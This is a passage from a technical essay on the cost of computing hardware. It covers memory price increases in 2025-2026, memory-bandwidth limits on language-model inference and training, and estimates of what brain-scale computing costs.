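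None of these figures includes the rest of the cluster, and Epoch AI's component costs exclude networking, host processors, cooling, power delivery and buildings. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold $43.03 billion of data-center computing products and $8.19 billion of networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking was 16% of these sales, compared with 44% of the Space Simulator's budget. This share is only a rough guide to a cluster's costs, since customers also buy network equipment from other suppliers.

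According to The Next Platform, xAI reportedly spent around $7 billion on Colossus, which has just over 200,000 Nvidia chips. That comes to about $35,000 per chip. An H100 at Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 would account for about 80% of that. Another machine, Horizon, has a total budget of $457 million, but The Next Platform estimates that only about $200 million is for the computer. The rest pays for changes to the data center, space, power and cooling. On that estimate, the whole project costs 2.3 times as much as the hardware, near the lower end of Bell and Gray's old range of two to five.

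### Computing per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in computing per dollar falls between the 41% implied by Moore's two-year doubling and the 59% implied by the 18-month rule. Computing per dollar rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or a doubling every 2.1 years, which is about the pace of Moore's law.

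The result also depends heavily on numerical precision. The table compares the H100 at its 2023 price of $30,000 with the GB300 at its mid-2025 price of about $42,000. Prices are not adjusted for inflation, and speeds exclude the sparsity mode, which skips zeros.

| Measure | H100 (gigaflop/s per dollar) | GB300 (gigaflop/s per dollar) | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both chips | 33 | 60 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
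| Lowest precision on each, multiplied by bits | 528 | 1,430 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit on the H100, 4-bit on the GB300 | 66 | 357 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

Progress was slower than Moore's law for programs that need 16 bits, but much faster than the 18-month rule for programs that could move from 8 bits to 4.

Multiplying by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does, removes only part of the effect. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit speed, about 2.5 petaflop/s, but the GB300 has 50% more 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's score for the GB300 is therefore about a third higher than for the GB200, even though the GB300 offers roughly 12% less 16-bit computing per dollar.

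The price record for the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientists need goes back further. The Next Platform estimates that a Cray-1A in 1977 cost $36.8 million in 2023 dollars, or $230 billion per peak teraflop/s. It expects Discovery, a machine planned for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2028, to be 42.5 billion times as fast and to cost about 109 times as much. By these figures, the price per teraflop/s falls by a factor of 390 million over 51 years, halving every 1.8 years, which is slightly faster than Moore's law.

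Prices at the end of that period may be going up. Aurora, a machine of nearly 2 exaflop/s delivered to Argonne National Laboratory in 2023, had a contract price of $500 million, or about $250 per teraflop/s. Intel wrote off $300 million of this because of delays, so the laboratory paid only about $100 per teraflop/s. At The Next Platform's guess of $4 billion, Discovery would cost about $590 per teraflop/s, but The Next Platform also reports reading that it might cost only $500 million, or about $74 per teraflop/s. The evidence for rising 64-bit prices therefore depends largely on which budget is right. The Next Platform does expect new machines in general to offer less ordinary 64-bit arithmetic per dollar than El Capitan, partly because AI demand has made graphics processors more expensive.

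### The rise in memory prices

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. The market research firm TrendForce publishes forecasts of contract prices, which large customers negotiate each quarter. Its forecasts for conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, were:

| Quarter | Forecast rise over the previous quarter | Earlier forecast for the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
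| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | 8–13% |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% | 55–60% |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% | – |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | – |

Together, these four increases multiply the price by 3.4 to 4.0. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reports that contract prices were at a record high in July, so they can't have dropped much in the spring, and the full rise was probably larger.

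Both forecasts were revised sharply upward. For late 2025, SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) gave a much higher figure than TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25, Server Demand Surges Ahead* (2025) had given two months earlier, in September. TrendForce (2026) then raised its forecast for early 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. The most recent figure in the table, from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), could also prove wrong.

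Other analysts also report rising memory prices, but their estimates of the increase differ. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that prices for some products nearly doubled in the year to early 2026, whereas TrendForce's forecasts imply a near tripling in two quarters. Long-term contracts and differences between products may explain some of the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for LPDDR5, a low-power type of DRAM, had more than tripled since early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

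Pritchard (2026) reports in *RAM Prices in 2027* that a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the standard PC memory, averaged about $675 ($21 per gigabyte) in American shops in late November 2026 and was still getting more expensive. The Los Alamos group paid about $235 per gigabyte for the Space Simulator's memory in 2002, so the price of DRAM capacity has fallen only 11-fold in 24 years. That is a halving every seven years, compared with every 14 months between Loki and the Space Simulator.

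Memory is in short supply mainly because AI servers and PCs compete for output from the same factories. The three largest DRAM makers have given most of their advanced capacity to server memory and HBM, leaving less for PCs and phones. HBM makes the shortage worse because it costs about three times as much to manufacture as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). Large customers have also reserved supply years ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments, which cover more than memory, grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

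HBM used to sell for four to five times as much as server DDR5, which made it worth the extra difficulty of making it. TrendForce expected that ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026 (I-Connect007, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*), and TechInsights found the prices already nearly equal in the second quarter. TrendForce calculated that a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of server DDR5 in early 2026. It expected manufacturers to use this to negotiate higher HBM prices for 2027 (Wccftech, *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, 2026).

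That would pass the DRAM shortage on to AI chips after a delay. TrendForce expects the next generation, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, 288 gigabytes, the amount in a GB300, would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

DRAM prices don't look likely to fall soon. In the same forecast, TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise a further 8–31% over 2027. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that the firm's central scenario puts the first broad fall in early 2028. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth had slowed, but that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less DRAM for two to three quarters.

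### Did computing per dollar fall?

Higher component prices probably have not cancelled out the gains from better chips for large AI buyers. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's forecast of $190 billion in capital spending for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices. Microsoft therefore expected to pay about 15% more for the same equipment. At Epoch AI's growth rate, four months of progress in chips offsets that increase.

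The effect could be larger. SemiAnalysis estimates memory at about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. If higher prices caused the whole change, the same data center would cost 31% more, which would offset about eight months of progress. This is an upper limit, because some of the increase in memory's share must come from buying more memory.

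TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives much higher shares of capital spending for DRAM and flash storage combined, at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These are hard to believe, because TrendForce also expects total spending to grow by 50% in 2027, which would mean that spending on everything except memory falls by 9% during a building boom. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter.

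New chips have partly offset higher memory prices for AI companies. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Computing per dollar probably still rose in 2026 for companies that could get the newest accelerators, but by less than the 49% trend. It fell for companies that bought more of the same machines.

PC buyers had no such compensation. If the DRAM in a $1,000 PC cost $100 and then rose to 3.4 to 4 times its earlier price, it would add $240 to $300 to the cost of a PC with the same processor. In EMSNow's *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets*, TrendForce expected PC and phone brands to raise retail prices, and it cut its forecast for 2026 notebook production from 1.7% growth to a 2.4% decline.

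This partly reverses the economics of Beowulf clusters. In the 1990s, scientists got cheap memory because PC buyers had already paid for the factories. Now AI companies outbid PC buyers for memory, which also raises the price for anyone building a small cluster from PC parts.

### Current devices compared

The table shows what $1,000 buys in four kinds of device, with the older H100 for comparison. Speeds and memory figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The GB300 and TPU prices are derived from Epoch AI's scores, the H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the prices for the last two devices are launch prices. All the prices predate most of the rise in memory costs.

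| Device | Price and date | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Teraflop/s per $1,000 | GB per $1,000 | GB/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, data center | $26,000, 2025 | 990 | 80 | 3,350 | 38 | 3.1 | 129 |
| Nvidia GB300, data center | about $42,000, 2025 | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 60 | 6.9 | 190 |
| Google TPU v6e, in-house | about $4,100 (procurement cost), 2025 | 918 | 32 | 1,640 | 224 | 7.8 | 400 |
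| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | $1,999, January 2025 | 210 | 32 | 1,792 | 105 | 16 | 896 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, desktop machine | $3,999, October 2025 | about 125 | 128 | 273 | 31 | 32 | 68 |

Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark at 1 petaflop/s, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with zero-skipping. Dividing by two to remove the zero-skipping gain and by four to convert to 16-bit numbers gives about 125 teraflop/s.

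No device is best on every measure. The TPU offers the most arithmetic per dollar, but only when priced at Google's own cost. The gaming card offers nearly five times as much bandwidth per dollar as the GB300. The DGX Spark has the most memory per dollar and the least bandwidth, because its processor and graphics chip share ordinary low-power DRAM. Its cost also depends most on memory prices. At November 2026 retail prices for DDR5, 128 gigabytes would cost about $2,700, two-thirds of the machine's launch price.

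### Clusters of consumer machines

For the price of one GB300, a buyer could get 14 RTX 5090s at their launch price, plus $1,000 per card toward host PCs. Together, the cards would have about 1.2 times the GB300's 16-bit speed, 1.6 times its memory and 3.1 times its memory bandwidth. The comparison slightly favors the RTX 5090s, since shops have often charged more than the launch price, but it shows why people still build clusters from consumer parts.

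The network is the main obstacle, as it was for the PlayStation clusters. To keep a Space Simulator processor at peak speed, a program had to do about 52 operations for every byte it sent. The same calculation for current hardware, counting traffic in one direction, gives:

| Connection | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations needed per byte sent |
|---|---|---|
| H100s joined by NVLink | 450 | 2,200 |
| RTX 5090s in one PC, PCI Express | 64 | 3,300 |
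| DGX Sparks, built-in 200-gigabit network port | 25 | 5,000 |
| RTX 5090s in separate PCs, 10-gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 | 168,000 |

Cards in the same PC are not much worse off than H100s, but spreading them over separate PCs with an affordable network raises the requirement 50-fold. Communication in data-center clusters is also slower between servers, because NVLink connects only the eight H100s within each server. Traffic between servers usually goes over Ethernet or InfiniBand, another network standard. *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2026) calls communication between nodes arguably the weakest link in many scientific programs, and notes that it has improved more slowly than processors.

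A consumer cluster therefore suits work that divides into independent jobs, such as running a separate copy of a small AI model on each card. If a model needs more than 32 gigabytes, the owner has to split it between cards, which then exchange data throughout the calculation. A DGX Spark can hold a model four times as large without splitting it, but reads it from memory at less than a sixth of the speed.

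### Buying and renting

Many users rent accelerators instead of buying them. Epoch AI's 2023 study compared purchase and rental prices by assuming that a chip lasts two years and that the cloud company keeps 40% of the rent as profit. On those assumptions, an H100 bought for $26,000 costs its owner $1.48 an hour if it runs all the time, and a cloud company would charge about $2.47. Buying is then cheaper for anyone who uses the chip more than 60% of the time.

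The owner also has to pay for the rest of the system. At Colossus's $35,000 per chip, the cost rises to $2.00 an hour, and the owner must keep the chip busy 81% of the time to beat the same rent. If the hardware lasts four years instead of two, the break-even point falls to about 40%. Electricity and staff would raise the break-even point. A university with occasional large jobs will usually do better renting, while an AI company that runs its chips day and night has good reason to buy.

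Some buyers can't afford to own all the computing capacity they need. The Next Platform puts the combined price of Discovery and another planned American machine, Solstice, at about $10 billion, which is more than the entire fiscal 2025 budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science ($8.24 billion). The publication expects the department to rent part of the capacity, probably for more than it would cost to own.

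## When memory bandwidth limits language models

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. Every two years, arithmetic improved by a factor of 3.0, memory by 1.6 and interconnects by 1.4. The gap between arithmetic and memory matters a great deal for language models because generating text takes very little arithmetic for each byte read from memory.

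### Arithmetic and bandwidth trends

The gap between individual machines has widened less than these figures suggest. A Space Simulator node in 2002 needed about 4.1 operations per byte to reach its 64-bit peak. Rubin, the accelerator in Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin systems, needs 208 at 16 bits, about 50 times as many. Part of the increase comes from the use of shorter numbers. Measured per number instead of per byte, the requirement rose about 13-fold, from 33 operations to 417.

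In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth and capacity each doubled about every four years, while 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. For Nvidia's datacenter chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 3.3 to 3.4 years for memory and 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth growth is larger per dollar. In the same data, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew about 41% a year, and bandwidth per dollar only 5–8%. At those rates, a buyer would get about 31 times as much arithmetic for the same money after a decade, but at most about twice as much bandwidth. HBM made chips faster but also more expensive, so it barely improved bandwidth per dollar.

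The table gives the ridge points of six recent accelerators, above which arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth is the limit. The specifications come from Patel and Singh, except Rubin's, which Nvidia publishes.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
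| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.37 | 313 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic increased sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold. But nearly all of the deterioration happened between the A100 and the H100. The H200 had the same arithmetic speed as the H100 with 43% more bandwidth, and Rubin's 16-bit balance is better than the H100's. One reason is that its HBM4 memory has 2,048 data pins per stack, twice as many as earlier generations, according to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. (Rubin's bandwidth is still lower than the 22 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.)

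The balance did get worse at 8 bits. Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H100 at that precision but has less than six times the bandwidth, so the ridge point rose from 591 to 911.

AI companies have compensated much as cluster builders did, by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, far faster than bandwidth per chip.

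### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by another number and adds the result to a sum, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations. If each weight takes up p bytes and the chip processes b tokens in one pass over the weights, then

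arithmetic intensity = 2Nb ÷ pN = 2b ÷ p

When the model reads a prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together because they are already available. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 16-bit weights gives 1,000 operations per byte, far above every ridge point in the table. When the model writes, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every token. With a single user, it does one operation per byte, and Rubin would reach about 0.5% of its 16-bit peak.

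Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel server processor. They compared GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, with BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once. The two models are about the same size and needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

Companies that run language models reduce this waste by batching: one pass over the weights produces the next token for many users' conversations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

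break-even batch = p × peak rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

Rubin breaks even at 2 × 4,000 ÷ (2 × 19.2), or 208, conversations with 16-bit weights. It breaks even at 456 with either 8-bit or 4-bit weights, because the chip does twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers. The H100 breaks even at 296 with either 16-bit or 8-bit weights.

Below the break-even batch, adding a conversation barely lengthens each step, since the chip has to read the weights anyway. Above it, each added conversation makes the step longer, and the cost per token stops falling. Using sustained instead of peak rates changes the break-even batch only slightly. Erdil assumes chips sustain 70% of peak arithmetic and 75% of peak bandwidth, which would lower Rubin's 8-bit figure to about 426.

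### The attention cache

The calculation so far leaves out the model's record of the conversation. To write each token, a language model compares it with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. The chip stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, known as keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Patel and Singh give the size of this attention cache (usually called the KV cache) as

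cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, these take 1.34 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and about 42 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

Batching doesn't help here, because every conversation has its own cache. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. The chip therefore does about 8 operations per byte of cache it reads, whether the batch contains one conversation or a thousand. This is far below the ridge point of any chip in the table.

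### Tokens per second and cost

Suppose a company runs Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on one GB300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. At $42,000 and two years of constant use, the chip costs $2.40 an hour, excluding the server, electricity and staff. Every conversation is 4,096 tokens long. At each step the chip reads 70 gigabytes of weights plus 1.34 gigabytes of cache per conversation:

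| Conversations | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 112 | 112 | $5.94 |
| 16 | 91 | 87 | 1,400 | $0.48 |
| 64 | 156 | 51 | 3,280 | $0.20 |
| 160 | 285 | 28 | 4,500 | $0.15 |

Batching cuts the cost 40-fold, but users get their answers at a quarter of the speed. At 160 conversations the memory is almost full, so the chip runs out of memory before it reaches its break-even batch of about 310. The arithmetic units are then busy only about 13% of the time, if the chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak.

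Without the cache, the cost at 160 conversations would be 4 cents per million tokens instead of 15. Even with unlimited memory capacity, reading the cache would keep the cost above 11 cents. If conversations grow to 128,000 tokens, only five fit in memory, and the cost rises to about $4.70.

Language models read a prompt much faster than they write a response. On the same assumption about 8-bit speed, the GB300 needs a little over a tenth of a second to process a 4,096-token prompt. Writing the same number of tokens for a single user takes about 37 seconds.

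The costs in the table are best-case figures, and would all be a third higher at Erdil's 75% of peak bandwidth. Companies also rarely choose the cheapest setting, because customers pay for speed. Excluding the specialist chipmaker Groq, the fastest provider of Llama 3 70B that Erdil cites from 2024 data delivered about 150 tokens per second at 90 cents per million tokens. A single GB300 can't reach that speed with 8-bit weights, even for one user.

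### Splitting a model across chips

To generate text faster, a company can divide the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. The chips have to combine their results about four times per layer, or 320 times per token for Llama 3 70B. Erdil estimates that each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds and that starting each calculation takes another 4, for a total of about 3.5 milliseconds. The model could therefore make no more than about 290 passes per second, however fast the memory.

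Newer chips have done little to raise this limit. The H100 has 3.2 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of the A100 and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth, but in Erdil's model the highest speed for one user of Llama 3 70B rises only 15%, from 132 to 152 tokens per second. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that network latency matters more than network bandwidth when a model generates text, because the messages are small and frequent.

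### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate groups of weights, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but different tokens in a batch need different experts. If each token uses one part in s of the expert weights, chosen independently of the other tokens, Erdil gives the share that the chip has to read at each step as

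share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, s is 32. With one conversation, the chip reads 3% of the expert weights. With 32 conversations it reads 64%, and with 100 it reads 96%. At 100 conversations, the chip moves nearly as much data as it would for an ordinary model of the same total size, but does only 1/32 of the arithmetic on the expert weights.

The break-even batch for those weights is therefore 32 times as large, about 14,600 conversations on Rubin instead of 456. A single chip cannot hold that many caches. Companies can spread the experts over many chips and pool the conversations so that each expert gets enough tokens. Erdil finds that this approach needs much less communication than slicing every weight matrix, but it works only for a company with very many simultaneous users.

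### Why training is different

Training is usually limited by arithmetic, because the model learns from text that already exists and can process millions of tokens between updates to its weights. The matrices are also large. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations and moves 3d² numbers, or d ÷ 3 operations per byte at 16 bits per number. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this is about 3,300 operations per byte, 16 times Rubin's ridge point. Epoch AI estimates that AI training achieves 20–70% of peak speed, compared with 5–20% for common supercomputing programs.

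An exception is training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because generating those answers has the same memory limits as ordinary text generation.

Larger clusters make communication harder. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each chip a copy of the model and different text. The chips then have to combine their results after every step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) shows that this requires each chip to receive about two numbers for every weight, however many chips take part.

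Training a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights requires sending 32 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.64 seconds at the 50 gigabytes per second available between H100 servers. With 4 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes at least 1.9 seconds on 100 H100s and at least 0.19 seconds on 1,000, so the larger cluster would spend most of its time communicating.

Builders avoid this by also dividing the model, giving different chips different layers or different slices of each matrix. Falcon-180B's developers combined all three methods on 4,096 chips. They had 64 groups of chips work on different text, split each group into 8 successive stages of layers, and divided each stage among 8 chips.

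According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a three-month training run on H100-era hardware could no longer use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, the run would become impossible with any number of chips.

Latency sets the second limit. Epoch AI assumes that a model with N weights trains on 20N tokens and that its chips have to communicate four times per layer at each step. The largest possible model is then

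N = training time × tokens per step ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

With three months, 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion weights.

The first limit may be about two years away. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI finds that such runs grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ in 2.3 years. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ operations for two newer models, Mythos and Spud, which would put the limit less than two years away.

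Both limits come from a theoretical model, and the first could change considerably. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that specialized high-bandwidth networks already on sale would raise it to about 10³⁰. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks connect 72 chips with fast links, compared with 8 in an H100 server. Processing more tokens per step would also raise the limit, to 3 × 10³⁰ if one published estimate of how far developers can increase that number is right. Faster chips alone could lower the limit. In Epoch AI's model, the H100 reaches it at a smaller training run than the A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network.

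### Moving less data

The cheapest remedies are changes to the model or the software. Storing weights in fewer bits helps most when the batch is small. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a compression method, can reduce weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. In the GB300 example, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would nearly double the speed for a single user, from 112 to 220 tokens per second. With 160 conversations, it would increase speed by only 14%, because most of the memory traffic is cache. Halving the bits per cached number would make the same batch 60% faster, if the answers remained good enough.

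Model designers have already made the cache much smaller. GPT-3, an older model in which every attention head has its own keys and values, would need 19.3 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens, 14 times as much as Llama 3 70B. Much of the difference comes from Llama 3 70B sharing each set of keys and values among eight heads. DeepSeek's models instead store a compressed version of the keys and values, which Patel and Singh say is about a tenth the size of the traditional cache.

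Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one pass over the large model's weights. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, as if it were reading a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that leaves the probabilities of its answers unchanged. If it accepts each guess with probability a and the small model makes g guesses, the average number of tokens per round is

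tokens per round = (1 − aᵍ) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses per round and an acceptance rate of 80%, speculative decoding produces an average of 2.95 tokens per round. If the small model that makes the guesses has 8 billion weights and the large one that checks them has 70 billion, the guesses add about 46% to the time of a round, so the text appears about twice as fast. Erdil's full model also gives a twofold speedup. He did not measure the speedup directly, but the leading provider's speed and price for Llama 3 70B were better than his model allows without speculative decoding or a similar method.

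The gain from speculative decoding depends on idle arithmetic units, so it disappears once a batch keeps them busy. With long conversations, a batch may never do so. Speculative decoding is especially useful then, because one reading of the cache serves several tokens.

### Faster memory

Groq and Cerebras put the memory on the processor chip itself. A Groq chip reads its memory at about 80 terabytes per second, ten times the bandwidth of a GB300, but holds only 230 megabytes, so running a 70-billion-weight model takes about 576 chips in nine racks. Patel and Singh report that this system delivers about 300 tokens per second to each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100.

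Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a complete system at $2–3 million. At $2.5 million, the system offers about 44 times as much bandwidth per dollar as a GB300, but only about 1/390 as much fast memory per dollar. By the paper's figures, it offers about 30% less peak 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's B200.

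Such systems therefore suit customers who will pay for very fast answers. Ma and Patterson consider on-chip memory alone insufficient, since models outgrew it and both companies later had to add external DRAM. But customers clearly want the speed. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and now sells Groq racks alongside Vera Rubin. The company projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-weight models, but nobody has yet published measurements to confirm this.

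HBM remains the standard choice. The bandwidth of one stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, but Ma and Patterson estimate that its price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin generates text at a tenth of the cost of the GB200 system. Bandwidth per chip rose only 2.4-fold, so most of that gain would have to come from other improvements, or from comparing the two systems at a speed at which the older one is inefficient.

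High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk first proposed, would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a typical HBM4 stack, and to match HBM4's reading speed of about 1.6 terabytes per second. Flash wears out when rewritten often, so it could store weights but not the constantly changing cache. Reading a full stack would take about 0.3 seconds, which would limit a model that fills the stack and uses all its weights for each token to about three tokens per second for each user. The extra capacity would mainly help mixtures of experts with few simultaneous users, since they read only a small part of their weights at each step.

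Another approach is to shorten the distance between memory and processor. Moving 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few. According to Ma and Patterson, placing the processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. Custom stacks could provide more bandwidth, but they are hard to cool. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes dense stacking in its plan to improve AI efficiency a thousandfold in ten years, which is a goal rather than a forecast based on measurements.

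Patel and Singh call computing inside memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall. Ma and Patterson disagree, at least for large models in data centers. They estimate that processors built into the memory chips could get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processors on separate chips nearby. But to use the built-in processors, programmers would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely communicate, whereas nearby processors could work on pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Memory with built-in processors would also hold less data and sell in smaller numbers, so it would cost more than mass-market DRAM.

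## What brain-scale computing costs in 2026

Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, that much computing now costs about $950, just under half the price of a $1,999 RTX 5090 gaming card. But he also put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte per synapse, and that much DDR5 cost about $2.1 million at American retail prices in November 2026.

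### Carlsmith's estimate of the arithmetic

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating how much arithmetic would be enough to do what the brain does:

- The mechanistic method counts the brain's working parts and the operations needed to model each one. For example, 10¹⁴ synaptic signals per second at ten operations each come to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
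- The functional method starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method starts from energy. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's principle), so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations.
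- The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. He gave less weight to the functional method because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers.

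A GB300 costs $42,000, and less than half of its peak 16-bit throughput is enough for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, takes 40 chips at peak throughput, or $1.7 million. On the same basis, 10²¹ FLOP/s costs about $17 billion.

These prices cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that the computer had enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he acknowledged that FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in brain modeling. One of his examples was a large simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than Izhikevich had, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

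### Measuring communication instead

AI Impacts tried a different unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark times a computer as it searches outward through a very large graph, following links from point to point, which tests how well the machine moves data. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* gives two reasons for using it: communication is probably a major bottleneck at the scale of a brain, and information transfer in the brain is easier to measure than computation.

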